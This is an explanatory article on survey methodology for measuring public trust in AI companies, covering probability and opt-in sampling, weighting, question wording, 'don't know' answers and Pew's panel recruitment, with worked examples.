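# Measuring public trust in frontier AI developers: probability samples, weighting and sensitivity checks

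## What a survey of trust in AI developers tries to estimate

Public trust in AI developers is the confidence that ordinary people have in the companies that build artificial intelligence. Polling organisations estimate it by asking a few hundred or a few thousand people a question and generalising from their answers to a whole population, usually the adults of one country. Governments, campaigners, researchers and AI companies now quote the results, often as a single percentage. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing whom the pollster asked and about which companies.

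A typical figure comes from a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, which asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) reports that 2% chose "a great deal", 6% "quite a bit", 25% "some", 38% "not too much" and 21% "none", while 6% were not sure and 1% gave no answer. The number most people quote is 59%, which combines "not too much" and "none".

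Pew's target quantity was the share of all US adults who would have picked one of those two answers if Pew had asked every one of them that week. Excluding people who were not sure or did not answer raises the estimate from 59% to 64%. A third of adults have confidence if "some" counts, but only 8% do if the threshold is "quite a bit" or more. All of these figures are correct readings of the same data, so anyone comparing two polls has to check that both pollsters counted the same answers.

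Which companies the question asks about matters as much. Debates about AI safety mostly concern frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for this industry, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), gives models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples of the frontier at that time. Pew's phrase "U.S. companies" excludes DeepSeek and includes every American bank or insurer that uses AI, so someone who answers "none" may be thinking of an insurer's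 claims software. The 59% is at best a proxy for confidence in frontier developers, and this question alone can't show how good a proxy it is.

### Trust and deserving it

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, use trust as their example of a construct, something nobody can observe directly. Researchers measure it indirectly, through questions about qualities such as another party's reliability, integrity or competence. The answers measure respondents' opinions, even when a question sounds like it is about the other party. For example, in November 2026 YouGov asked Americans *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026). The results measure only Americans' opinions of those leaders.

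Whether a developer deserves trust depends on how well it tests its models, whether it reports accidents and whether it keeps its promises. SB 53 requires large developers to publish some evidence of this, including summaries of their risk assessments. A higher trust figure is not necessarily better, because people may trust a reckless company or distrust a careful one. If trust fell after a company disclosed a serious failure, the fall would be a sign that people were paying attention.

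Governments and researchers want estimates of public trust for different reasons. Canada's government called trust the "north star" of its 2026 AI strategy and, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, cited a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked the country 42nd of 47. That study measured trust in AI systems rather than in their developers. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) treats public perceptions as critical to the legitimacy of governments' own use of AI. Dreksler and colleagues argue that surveys pick up effects of AI on people that are hard to measure otherwise, and give those people some voice in how companies and governments handle AI.

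Companies also have an interest in the results. Anthropic (2026) runs its own survey series, which it presents as a way to learn the public's hopes and concerns and address them better. In the first results, 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) used polling to put pressure on lawmakers, telling them that siding with the industry put them "on the wrong side of public opinion". Shortly before the US midterm elections, Johnson (2026) argued in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that distrust of AI company leaders could affect the vote.

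### From a sample to a population

The population of a survey estimate is the group it describes. That group should fit the claim being made, such as voters for an argument about an election or all adults for a claim about the country. Headlines often leave the population out. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reported a survey by CNBC and Generation Lab that covered Americans aged 18 to 34. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters, although its title refers to Americans.

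To reach a population, a pollster needs a sampling frame, which is a list to draw people from. The UK government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) wanted to know how adults across the country use technology, including AI, and used the Royal Mail's file of postal addresses as its frame. It drew 83,694 addresses at random, wrote to each with logins for up to four adults, sent reminders, and ended with 30,698 usable responses. This is a probability sample because the addresses were drawn at random, so DSIT knows how likely each one was to be selected. Pew applies the same principle to a standing panel.

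People in an opt-in sample sign themselves up, through advertisements or websites that pay for answers, so nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included. Opt-in samples are the most common kind of convenience sample, which researchers use because the people in it are easy to reach. Anthropic's 51,993 respondents came from YouGov's opt-in panel.

Hardly any sample matches its population, so pollsters give each respondent a weight, a number that sets how much that person's answer counts. Anthropic aimed for about 1,000 respondents in most states and about 500 in Wyoming. California has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming, so each Californian's answer has to count roughly thirty times as much. Anthropic also weighted on age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, using population shares from the census. Pollsters can only weight on traits that they have recorded and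 an outside source has counted, so they can't weight on trust itself, which no census measures.

The margin of error, finally, is the range that the luck of the draw would produce around an estimate. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 5,119 people and *p* at one half, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points. Pew reports 1.6, because unequal weights make a sample a little less precise. The "95%" means that if Pew repeated the survey a hundred times, about 95 of the resulting ranges should contain the true value, provided that chance in sampling was the only source of error.

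### Why a bigger poll can be further from the truth

Survey estimates usually contain bias as well as random error. Random error shrinks as the sample grows, but halving it takes four times as many respondents. Bias is error that shifts the estimate in the same direction however many people answer.

Suppose a country has one million adults, of whom 600,000, or 60%, lack confidence in AI companies. One pollster draws 400 adults at random, and all of them reply. The margin of error is 4.8 points, so about 95 in 100 such polls would give a figure between 55% and 65%. A second pollster posts a survey online, and 6.5% of the adults who are confident in AI companies respond, compared with 4% of those who are not. That gives 50,000 responses, 26,000 from confident adults and 24,000 from those who lack confidence. The second pollster therefore reports that 48% lack confidence, with a margin of error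 of 0.4 points, although the true figure is 12 points higher.

Both kinds of error fit into one expression, in which *b* is the bias:

$$\text{average squared error} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + b^2$$

For the online poll, the first term is close to zero and the second is 0.12 squared. A random sample of about 17 people would have the same typical error as the poll. If the rival doubled the poll to 100,000 respondents and people joined at the same relative rates, the result would still be 48%, but the printed margin of error would drop to 0.3 points, making the wrong answer look more certain.

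If confident people joined more often only because they were younger, the rival could weight the online sample to the census age distribution and recover the 60%. But if confident people are more willing to join within every age group, then every age group's figure is too low, and reweighting the groups cannot correct it. This link between taking the survey and the opinion itself, which remains after weighting, is called hidden selection. A gap of 2.5 percentage points in willingness to join was enough to turn a clear majority into a minority, and the pollster cannot observe the gap directly because the people who didn't join gave no answers.

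The example was chosen to produce a large error. If both groups had joined at 5%, the online poll would have been very accurate. Researchers measure the bias in real opt-in polls by comparing the results with benchmarks, which are trusted outside figures such as an official vote count. In Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, opt-in samples missed benchmarks by 5.8 points on average and probability panels by 2.6. Trust in AI companies has no benchmark, so the case for believing a trust figure has to rest on how the pollster got it.

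### Where error gets in

Dreksler and colleagues trace the difficulties of opinion research to the sample and the content of the questionnaire. Coverage, selection and nonresponse are problems with the sample.

- Coverage error arises when the frame leaves people out. Anthropic describes its survey as one of internet users aged 16 and over, yet weights the results to all residents of that age, so online people stand in for those who are offline. In Britain DSIT found that only 46% of people aged 85 and over had used the internet in the past three months. It had sent paper questionnaires to some addresses, including those where it expected every resident to be 65 or older.
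- Selection error arises when some people in the population are likelier than others to enter the sample and the weights do not make up for it. The KPMG and Melbourne study ran online, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from Stanford University, cautions that its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians at large.
- Nonresponse error arises when the people who decline differ from those who answer. DSIT, with a random sample and repeated reminders, heard from an estimated 21% of the adults at its addresses. A low rate does no harm by itself; harm comes when willingness to answer goes with the opinion. Random selection gives no immunity here. In Pew's comparison, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, a sign that people who vote are also people who answer surveys.
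- Question wording can move answers even in a perfect sample. Anthropic asked about trust in AI companies "to make decisions", Pew about confidence that companies will act responsibly, and nobody should expect the two percentages to match.
- False answers come from people who click at random, misremember or say what sounds acceptable. DSIT discarded 1,477 of 32,175 completed questionnaires after quality checks.

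The margin of error reflects only chance variation in who is sampled, so Anthropic's national margin of 0.6 points does not show how far the 15% estimate may be from the true figure.

### A level, a trend and a cause

How much an error matters depends on the claim being made. "59% of US adults lack confidence" is a claim about a level, and bias affects these claims most because it shifts the estimate by its full amount. If distrustful people were over-represented by 5 points after weighting, the true share would be 54%.

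A claim about change is more reliable in one respect, because a bias that affects two surveys equally cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Pew asked its question in August 2024 and again in February 2026, and 59% lacked confidence both times. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, split the answers by party and found that this share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats (both groups include independents who lean that way). Each group makes up a little under half of the sample, so chance alone could produce a change of roughly 3 points. Both shifts are larger than that, so they look real.

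But the bias cancels only if both it and the survey method stay the same. Gottfried and colleagues also report that chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. In 2024, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had *ever used* one; in 2026, it asked everyone whether they *ever use* one. These changes may explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it, given its size. Comparisons between groups likewise require the bias to be the same in each group. If distrustful Democrats are more willing to take surveys than distrustful Republicans, the results can show a party gap where none exists.

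The claim that using AI raises trust is causal, and even a flawless sample cannot establish it alone. Anthropic found that people who use AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution on its list, including AI companies, more than other respondents did. Using AI may have made them more trusting, but it is just as possible that trusting people took up AI sooner. Among the non-users in Pew's survey, 45% named doubts about chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them, and 54% named worry about their personal information, so for some people distrust evidently comes before the decision not to use AI. A third factor, called a confounder, may also affect both use and trust. Anthropic's heavy users were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated, and the company suspects that their lower level of worry reflects the outlook of early adopters.

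Chatbot use grew considerably between Pew's two surveys, but confidence in companies did not change. This is some evidence against the idea that use strongly raises trust, though bad news about the industry could have cancelled the effect. Settling the question would require an experiment that assigns some people to use AI and others not to. Without one, an analyst can still calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the whole association between use and trust.

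## How the question changes the answer

Several American pollsters asked about trust in the companies behind AI in 2026, each with a different question. Pew Research Center, whose February survey produced the 59% figure, asked about confidence in "U.S. companies". In May, Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults for a survey it runs with Bentley University and asked, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). In response, 27% answered "a lot" or "some" (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll asked about trust in "the leaders of AI companies" and published the results in September (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It found that 24% of adults had a lot of trust or some, while 74% had not so much or none at all.

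Morning Consult, a market research company, asks Americans whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives its results for the leading AI brands, along with those of a separate survey about "AI companies" in general. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 1,690 adults judged whether AI companies do more good or more harm. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has no question about trust in companies. Its nearest item is about regulation, which can't substitute for a trust question because people can want more regulation of a company they trust.

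| Poll (2026) | What people judged | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Five steps from "a great deal" down to "none", with "some" in the middle, plus "not sure" | 33% at least some; 59% not too much or none |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | A lot, some, not much, none at all | 27% a lot or some |
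| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot, some, not so much, none at all | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or none |
| Laughlin, 6 May | Whether AI companies can be trusted to use AI responsibly | Can or cannot be trusted | "Cannot" leads by 14 points |
| Laughlin, March–April | Trust in OpenAI to do the right thing | A lot, some, not much, not at all, don't know | 32% trust; 23% distrust; 44% don't know |
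| Laughlin, March–April | Trust in Anthropic to do the right thing | The same | 17% trust; 9% distrust; 73% don't know |
| Verasight, 18–19 June | Whether AI companies do more good or more harm | Five steps, with "about equal" in the middle | 27% more good; 37% equal; 37% more harm |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | Government regulation of AI | Too little, about right, too much | 68% too little |

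A change of opinion probably explains little of the gap between the headline distrust figures of 59% in February and 74% in September. Quinnipiac also asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share expecting more harm went from 55% to 53%.

The answer choices explain some of the gap. Pew offered "not sure", and 7% either chose it or gave no answer, compared with about 2% who gave Quinnipiac no opinion. Leaving those people out of both polls narrows the gap from 15 points to 12. The word "some" also has a different meaning in each scale. It is the middle of Pew's five steps, so a lukewarm person can choose it without taking a side. Quinnipiac's scale had four steps and no middle, and "some" counts as trust. Gallup's scale has the same problem, since the step below "some" is "not much", the label that Tech.co's *Survey* quoted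 from an earlier round.

Scale steps don't adequately explain the gap in the lowest category, where 21% told Pew they had no confidence and 45% told Quinnipiac they had no trust at all. A more plausible explanation is that Quinnipiac asked about "leaders" and Pew about "U.S. companies", since people may distrust a group of executives more readily than companies in general. But Quinnipiac also interviews by telephone and Pew mostly online, so these polls can't show how much of the 24-point gap comes from the word "leaders". To find out, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and give each half a different wording.

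Comparisons between groups depend less on the question. Republicans trust companies more than Democrats do in Pew's poll, are the most trusting political group in Gallup's, at 35%, and rate AI brands higher than Democrats do in Laughlin's data. Young adults are among the least trusting on both measures that report their results. Among people aged 18 to 29, 20% trust businesses with AI, and Gen Z gives AI brands the lowest ratings of any generation.

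The party gap may partly reflect who is in government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from August 2024, under President Biden, with answers from February 2026, under President Trump. The share of Democrats without confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. Each party's answers about companies moved in the same direction as its answers about government, by 6 or 7 points. Some respondents may have associated the companies with the administration and judged them accordingly.

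### What a middle answer does

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five probability surveys of views on AI in general. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the positive group depended heavily on whether the pollster offered a middle answer. When Gallup offered one, 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39% said more harm, and 9% said more good. In Quinnipiac's March survey, which had no middle answer, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good.

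The two questions also differ because Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, and people tend to be more hopeful about themselves than about society. In Pew's survey, 16% expected AI to be positive for society and 23% for them personally, a difference that looks too small to explain a 25-point gap. Most of the gap probably comes from people with mixed views who lean favourable when they have to choose.

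Leaving out respondents who answered "equal" may exaggerate the hostility. Among Gallup's respondents who took a side, 81% said "more harm", compared with 62% of Quinnipiac's respondents, who were offered no middle option. An analyst who drops the "equal" answers assumes that those people would split like everyone else, and this comparison suggests they wouldn't.

People can also choose a middle answer for very different reasons. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted to do a better job on thirteen issues, with "both equally" and "neither" among the choices. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% "neither", the highest share for "neither" on any of the thirteen issues. Some of the 49% presumably distrust both parties on AI, while others don't know what either party thinks about it. The pollster would need a follow-up question to tell them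 apart.

### The industry, the company, its leaders and its products

Roser's finding that negative views outnumber positive ones does not hold for named brands. In Laughlin's data, the share of people who said AI companies can't be trusted to use AI responsibly was 14 points higher than the share who said they can. But trust exceeded distrust by an average of 8.5 points in April across ten AI brands, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

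The brand question asked about doing "the right thing", which is a vaguer and easier test than using AI responsibly. It also offered "don't know", which removed many people who might have guessed. Consumer brands generally score well on this question, and AI's average is positive even though it has the tenth-highest distrust of the 198 categories Morning Consult tracks. A positive score is therefore weak evidence that the public trusts a developer with anything dangerous.

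AI products often get higher trust scores than the companies that make them. In Laughlin's figures for the United States, ChatGPT scores +18 and OpenAI scores +9. Many people who like ChatGPT may not connect it with OpenAI, or may like the product but not the company. When Pew asked adults for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and only 1% named technology companies.

Measured trust in AI products also varies with wording. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked how much of the time people could trust information generated by AI, and 21% said most or almost all of the time. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 35% trusted AI at least a fair amount. In Verasight's survey, 45% agreed that they trusted AI tools to give them accurate information. Someone who relies on a chatbot for recipes but not for medical advice could honestly give a distrustful answer to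 Quinnipiac ("only some of the time") and a trusting one to Verasight ("somewhat agree").

Results about leaders depend even more on the question format. Laughlin gave people lists of statements about AI companies to tick. Only 12% ticked that the leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28% ticked that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% ticked neither. An unticked box can mean disagreement, indifference or haste, so the 12% does not imply that 88% distrust the leaders. Quinnipiac, which asked everyone directly, found that 74% had little or no trust.

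YouGov asked in November about the leaders of "major AI companies" as a group, so the answers don't measure trust in any particular chief executive, though a respondent may have had one famous person in mind. The News International's headline that 75% of young Americans don't trust Anthropic's chief executive is about one person, but the figure means little without the share of respondents who had heard of him.

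### Competence, goodwill and honesty

Even when the object of trust is clear, people can mean different things by the word. The best-known account comes from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). According to the summary of this line of work in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026), trust rests on three judgments about the other party: whether it is capable (competence), whether it has your interests at heart (benevolence, or goodwill), and whether it keeps to acceptable principles, such as telling the truth (integrity, or honesty).

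People can trust a developer in one respect and not another. It might be brilliant at building models but careless about who gets hurt, or well-meaning but unable to control what it has built. Pew's word "responsibly" could cover skill, intentions and control, so its 59% mixes judgments of all three in unknown proportions. Anthropic's 15% comes from a question about letting AI companies make decisions, so it also reflects views on who should hold power.

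Laughlin's checklist roughly separates belief in AI companies' competence from belief in their goodwill or honesty. Of the adults surveyed, 24% ticked that the companies are innovative and their technology impressive, and the same share ticked that the products help people do their jobs. Only 13% ticked that the companies sincerely want to limit harm, and 13% that they are upfront about limitations and risks. Belief in the companies' competence was therefore nearly twice as common as belief in their goodwill or honesty, and the comparison is reasonably fair because all four statements had the same format. Verasight found something similar when it asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed. Only 9% thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, while 43% thought they mainly wanted to benefit themselves and 33% weren't sure.

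Lai and colleagues tried to build a proper scale, a set of questions whose combined score measures trust better than any single question could. They started with 14 statements, tried them on 127 people, and revised them after interviewing 68 students and teachers. Then they surveyed 934 Chinese adults in two waves. They used the first wave for factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together, and the second to test whether the same groups appeared in new data. Ten statements survived, in three groups:

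- Instrumental trust (three statements): the tools are capable, stable and meet the user's needs.
- Relational trust (four statements): the tools show care and warmth, communicate appropriately and can handle emotional tasks.
- Transparency-grounded trust (three statements): the respondent would trust the tools more if they explained how they work, explained their outputs or gave sources.

The three-group model fitted the second-wave data far better than a model with a single kind of trust, scoring 0.967 against 0.767 on a common index of fit where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that trust in a chatbot has several parts, but much weaker evidence about how to measure trust in a developer.

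The main problem is that the scale no longer includes any statements about honesty. The researchers dropped the two integrity statements because people's answers to them correlated with their answers about competence. That makes sense for software, because telling the truth is mostly part of a chatbot working well. A company, though, can be highly competent and still mislead the public about a risk. The interviewees worried about privacy, copyright and accountability, but their concerns were mostly about developers and platforms, and the researchers treated them as context for trust in the tool rather than as part of it.

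The transparency statements are also conditional. Suppose someone strongly disagrees with every statement about capability and warmth, scoring 1 out of 5, but strongly agrees that explanations and sources would help, scoring 5. Their overall score is the average of the three groups of statements, (1 + 1 + 5)/3, or about 2.3. Someone who has just as little trust, but whom no explanation could persuade, scores 1. The scale therefore counts a wish for evidence as trust. When Lai and colleagues analysed the three groups of statements together, a high transparency score was associated with less frequent use of AI.

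The scale's respondents were recruited through an online survey platform. Their average age was 29, and two-thirds had degrees. An English-language pollster who replaced "generative AI tools" with "OpenAI" in the scale would also need to restore the honesty statements, ask about present trust rather than conditional trust, and test the revised scale on a new sample.

### Companies that people don't know

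Any question about a named developer reaches people who have never heard of it. When Alvarez and colleagues showed registered voters a list of companies in March 2026, 96% had heard of Google, 74% of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. In June, Verasight used a list that paired products with their makers. Among all adults, 90% were aware of "ChatGPT (OpenAI)" and 51% were aware of each of "Claude (Anthropic)" and "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)".

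The jump from 15% to 51% for xAI is mostly a wording effect. Both lists gave only DeepSeek's name, and its figure was lower in June (31%) than in March (42%), so Verasight's respondents were not simply better informed. They recognised Grok or Musk. A question about "xAI" and a question about "Elon Musk's AI company" would therefore measure opinions of very different things.

People may also claim to know a company when they don't. Alvarez and colleagues tested this by adding a made-up company, Moros, to their list, and 1.8% of voters said they had heard of it. If people claimed to know real companies at the same rate, false claims would account for at most about 2 points of xAI's 15% and hardly matter for Anthropic. Voters aged 18 to 30 were about 3 points more likely than those over 65 to say they knew Moros, but 29 points more likely to say they knew DeepSeek, so overclaiming explains little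 of the age gap. The test doesn't measure how much people know beyond the name.

Often it isn't much. About half of Americans have heard of Anthropic, but only about a quarter gave Laughlin's pollsters an opinion on whether to trust it, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% use its chatbot, Claude. This makes the treatment of "don't know" answers more important than almost anything else in a brand poll. On the full base, 32% of adults trust OpenAI and 17% trust Anthropic, so OpenAI has nearly twice as many people who trust it. Without the "don't know" answers, the order reverses:

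$$\text{OpenAI: } \frac{32}{32+23} = 58\% \qquad \text{Anthropic: } \frac{17}{17+9} = 65\%$$

Both calculations are correct, but they describe different people. The 65% comes from roughly one adult in four, who are unlikely to resemble the rest. In the Caltech survey by Alvarez and colleagues, awareness of Anthropic was 26 points higher among voters with postgraduate degrees than among those with at most a high school diploma, and 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans. Nobody knows what the other three-quarters would think if they learned more about the company.

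The share of people who distrust xAI ranges from a small minority to a majority, depending on who is included in the base. Eleven percent of all adults distrust the company. Laughlin puts distrust at 37% among those who are aware of it, and it is about 55% among those with an opinion.

Leaving out a "don't know" option doesn't solve the problem, because people without an opinion then make one up. The Annenberg Public Policy Center gave some idea of how settled opinions about AI are by interviewing the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country hardly changed, at 42% and then 39%, but the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64. Many people had changed their answers in opposite directions, so the changes largely cancelled out. Some of them may have had good reasons. Others probably picked whatever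 seemed right that day, and opinions about an unfamiliar developer are likely to be even less stable.

### Agreement and question order

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This inflates the percentage who agree in every agree-or-disagree question. Agreeing with any of the ten statements in the Chinese scale counts as trust, so anyone with this habit gets a high trust score. Verasight mixed five favourable statements about AI with four unfavourable ones, which helps to identify people who agree with everything but doesn't correct the percentage for any one statement.

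A pollster can estimate the habit by showing opposite statements to random halves of the sample. Suppose one half reads "AI companies are honest about the risks of their products" and the other half reads that they are dishonest. Let *a* be the share of people who agree with anything, and *p* the share of everyone else who think the companies are honest. The shares agreeing with each version are then

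$$A_{\text{honest}} = a + (1-a)p \qquad A_{\text{dishonest}} = a + (1-a)(1-p)$$

Some respondents agree with a statement whatever it says, which can be corrected for by testing both a favourable statement and its opposite. If a share *a* of respondents agree with any statement, and a share *p* of the rest hold the favourable view, agreement is *a* + (1 − *a*)*p* with the favourable statement and *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) with its opposite. The two add up to 1 + *a*. If 40% agree with the favourable statement and 75% with its opposite, the total is 115%, so *a* is 15% and *p* is 29%. A pollster who had used only the favourable statement would have published 40%. The calculation assumes that the statements are true opposites and that everyone has a view. It is usually simpler to avoid agree/disagree statements and ask "How honest or dishonest are AI companies about the risks of their products?"

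Earlier questions can change later answers by bringing certain things to mind. In Verasight's published order, the question about whether AI companies do good or harm comes last, after questions about biological weapons, cyberattacks, job losses and AI that humans can't shut down. The share who answered "more harm", 37%, might have been lower if the question had come first, but there is no way to check this if everyone got the questions in the same order.

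Pew randomised whether people saw the question about companies or the one about government first, and varied whether the answers ran from most to least confident or the reverse. Randomising the order spreads order effects evenly and lets the pollster measure them by comparing the groups, but it doesn't remove them. It also doesn't protect against the effects of earlier questions. In Pew's published order, people had already been asked whether AI is advancing too quickly and whether it will make their personal information less secure.

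### Asking about a safety claim

Questions about a developer's safety claim are the hardest to ask, because most respondents will never have heard of the claim. Verasight asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine if an Anthropic model was safe. The government got 30%, Anthropic got 14%, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Someone who left out the 56% could report that Americans prefer the government by more than two to one, even though only 44% of respondents chose either.

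Alternatively, a pollster can explain the claim before asking people to judge it. The pollster would first ask whether they had heard of it, since that can't be asked after the explanation. The description should then say what the company tested and what it concluded, without words such as "rigorous" or "alarming". It could read, "An AI company tested whether its newest model could help someone make a biological weapon. It concluded that the model adds little to what people can already find online." The survey should then ask how likely the conclusion is to be correct, with "don't know" among the answers. It should ask about trust in the company separately, because a person can distrust a company and still believe a particular result.

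When a survey gives respondents two sentences on a subject before asking about it, the answers show what people think after reading that text. These answers can help predict how the public might react to an announcement, but they don't measure current public opinion, and a report should distinguish between the two.

Since no description is perfectly neutral, the pollster should write several and assign them to respondents at random. One version might say "An AI company" and another "OpenAI". A second random split could vary whether the company or an outside laboratory did the testing. Together the two splits produce four versions, which let the pollster see whether outside testing raises trust more for a named company than for an unnamed one.

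Verasight ran an experiment of this kind in June 2026, about a policy rather than a safety claim. All respondents read about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. The survey attributed the proposal to Senator Bernie Sanders for 841 people and to "a Senator" for 849. Support was 64% among those who saw Sanders's name and 69% among those who didn't. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 5 points between groups of that size, so the effect is borderline. Strong support and strong opposition were both 3 points higher when Sanders's name appeared, as one would expect with a divisive politician, but gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

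The version without a name still told people that a senator was behind the proposal. Similarly, attributing a safety claim to "an AI company" hides which company made it but still tells people that the claim comes from an interested party. Measuring the effect of knowing this would take a third version that gives no source.

An AI developer's name will usually have less effect than a famous senator's, because fewer people recognise it. If Anthropic's name lowered belief in a claim by 10 points among the 47% of voters who have heard of the company, and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 4.7 points. A pollster who found no clear difference might conclude that the source doesn't matter, even though it mattered a good deal to people who knew the company. Asking respondents at the start whether they have heard of the company lets the pollster analyse those people separately.

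## How a probability panel is recruited and weighted

Even a well-worded question gives a misleading percentage if the wrong mix of people answers it. Pew's finding that 59% of US adults lack confidence in AI companies comes from 5,119 members of its American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take its surveys. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe in *Methodology* how Pew ran that survey, Wave 187. Pew followed the same steps for Wave 195 in June 2026. Its document for that wave, *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, lists every weighting variable and the response rate at each stage.

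### From a letter to a panel member

About once a year, Pew draws a random sample of homes from the US Postal Service's list of delivery addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each home a letter and a little money, and asks the adult with the next birthday to take a survey. Pew's choice is then unrelated to people's opinions, whereas the person who opens the post may be untypical of the household. At the end of the survey, Pew invites that adult to join the panel. Nobody can volunteer, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*. Some members joined before 2018, when Pew recruited by dialling random telephone numbers.

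In some years Pew invites extra people from groups that are small or underrepresented in its panel. It did this for Hispanic adults in 2019, Black adults in 2022 and Asian adults in 2023. For 2024, the groups were young adults, people without a college degree and some religious minorities (Gramlich, 2024, *Q&A*).

The main advantage of a panel is speed. Pew Research Center's *2025 Cross-Sectional Engagement Survey methodology* describes a survey of a fresh sample of addresses. Pew's contractor, SSRS, wrote to 20,751 homes, enclosing one or two dollar bills. It sent reminders to those that didn't respond, and then a paper questionnaire with another $5. Collecting 5,393 responses, a response rate of 28%, took almost five months, while Wave 187 of the panel took a week. That speed is a considerable benefit when measuring opinions about AI companies, which a single incident could change.

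For Wave 187, Pew selected 5,854 panelists. It took every Asian member and chose the others at rates meant to make the respondents resemble the population. SSRS invited most of them by email, sent up to two reminders, and offered between $5 and $15, with more for people who are harder to reach. Of those selected, 5,119 (87%) responded. Pew discarded seven more people after checking for careless answers, such as always choosing the first option.

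Of the 5,119 respondents, 189 answered by telephone. Until early 2024, Pew gave people without internet access a tablet and a data plan, but this reached offline Americans less well than Pew had hoped, so it now offers phone interviews. Gallup (2022) objects to providing tablets because a person who receives internet access is no longer offline and can't represent people who are. The objection is especially relevant to surveys about AI, since someone with a new tablet can use it to try a chatbot.

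Panel membership could change people's opinions, an effect researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who has answered several surveys about AI might start following news about it. Gramlich reports that Pew looked for such effects in 2021 and found no evidence that they distorted its estimates of news consumption, partisanship or voting, though joining the panel slightly increased voter registration. Opinions about AI companies may be easier to shift than partisanship, because many people have thought little about the subject. Pew usually invites only part of the panel to each survey, which may limit the effect.

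### What a 3% response rate means

Pew puts the cumulative response rate at 3% for both waves. For Wave 195 it published the four stages behind this number. Of the people Pew tried to recruit, 12% took the recruitment survey, and 74% of those it then invited to join agreed. When the wave began, 40% of the people who had agreed were still active, and 86% of the panelists selected for the wave responded:

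$$0.12 \times 0.74 \times 0.40 \times 0.86 = 0.031$$

Out of 1,000 people, about 120 took the recruitment survey, 89 agreed to join, 36 were still active, and 31 would have responded to Wave 195. Most of the loss happened before people joined the panel. The 86% measures how reliably panelists respond, not how willing the public is to take part.

Part of the loss is deliberate, because Pew retires some members from groups that the panel over-represents. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains that Democrats with college degrees tend to stay active longer than others, so Pew retires them at a higher rate. This makes the panel more balanced but presumably lowers the published response rate.

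A response rate of 3% doesn't reveal how large the error is. Before any weighting, the error from nonresponse is

$$\text{bias} = (1-r)\,(p_{\text{respondents}} - p_{\text{others}})$$

where *r* is the response rate and each *p* is the share of that group who lack confidence in AI companies. If respondents and everyone else have the same opinions, the bias is zero, even at 3%. If respondents are 10 points more likely to lack confidence, the poll is 9.7 points too high. With a response rate of 28% and the same 10-point difference, it would still be 7.2 points too high. Raising the response rate therefore does little good unless the additional people have different opinions from those who responded readily.

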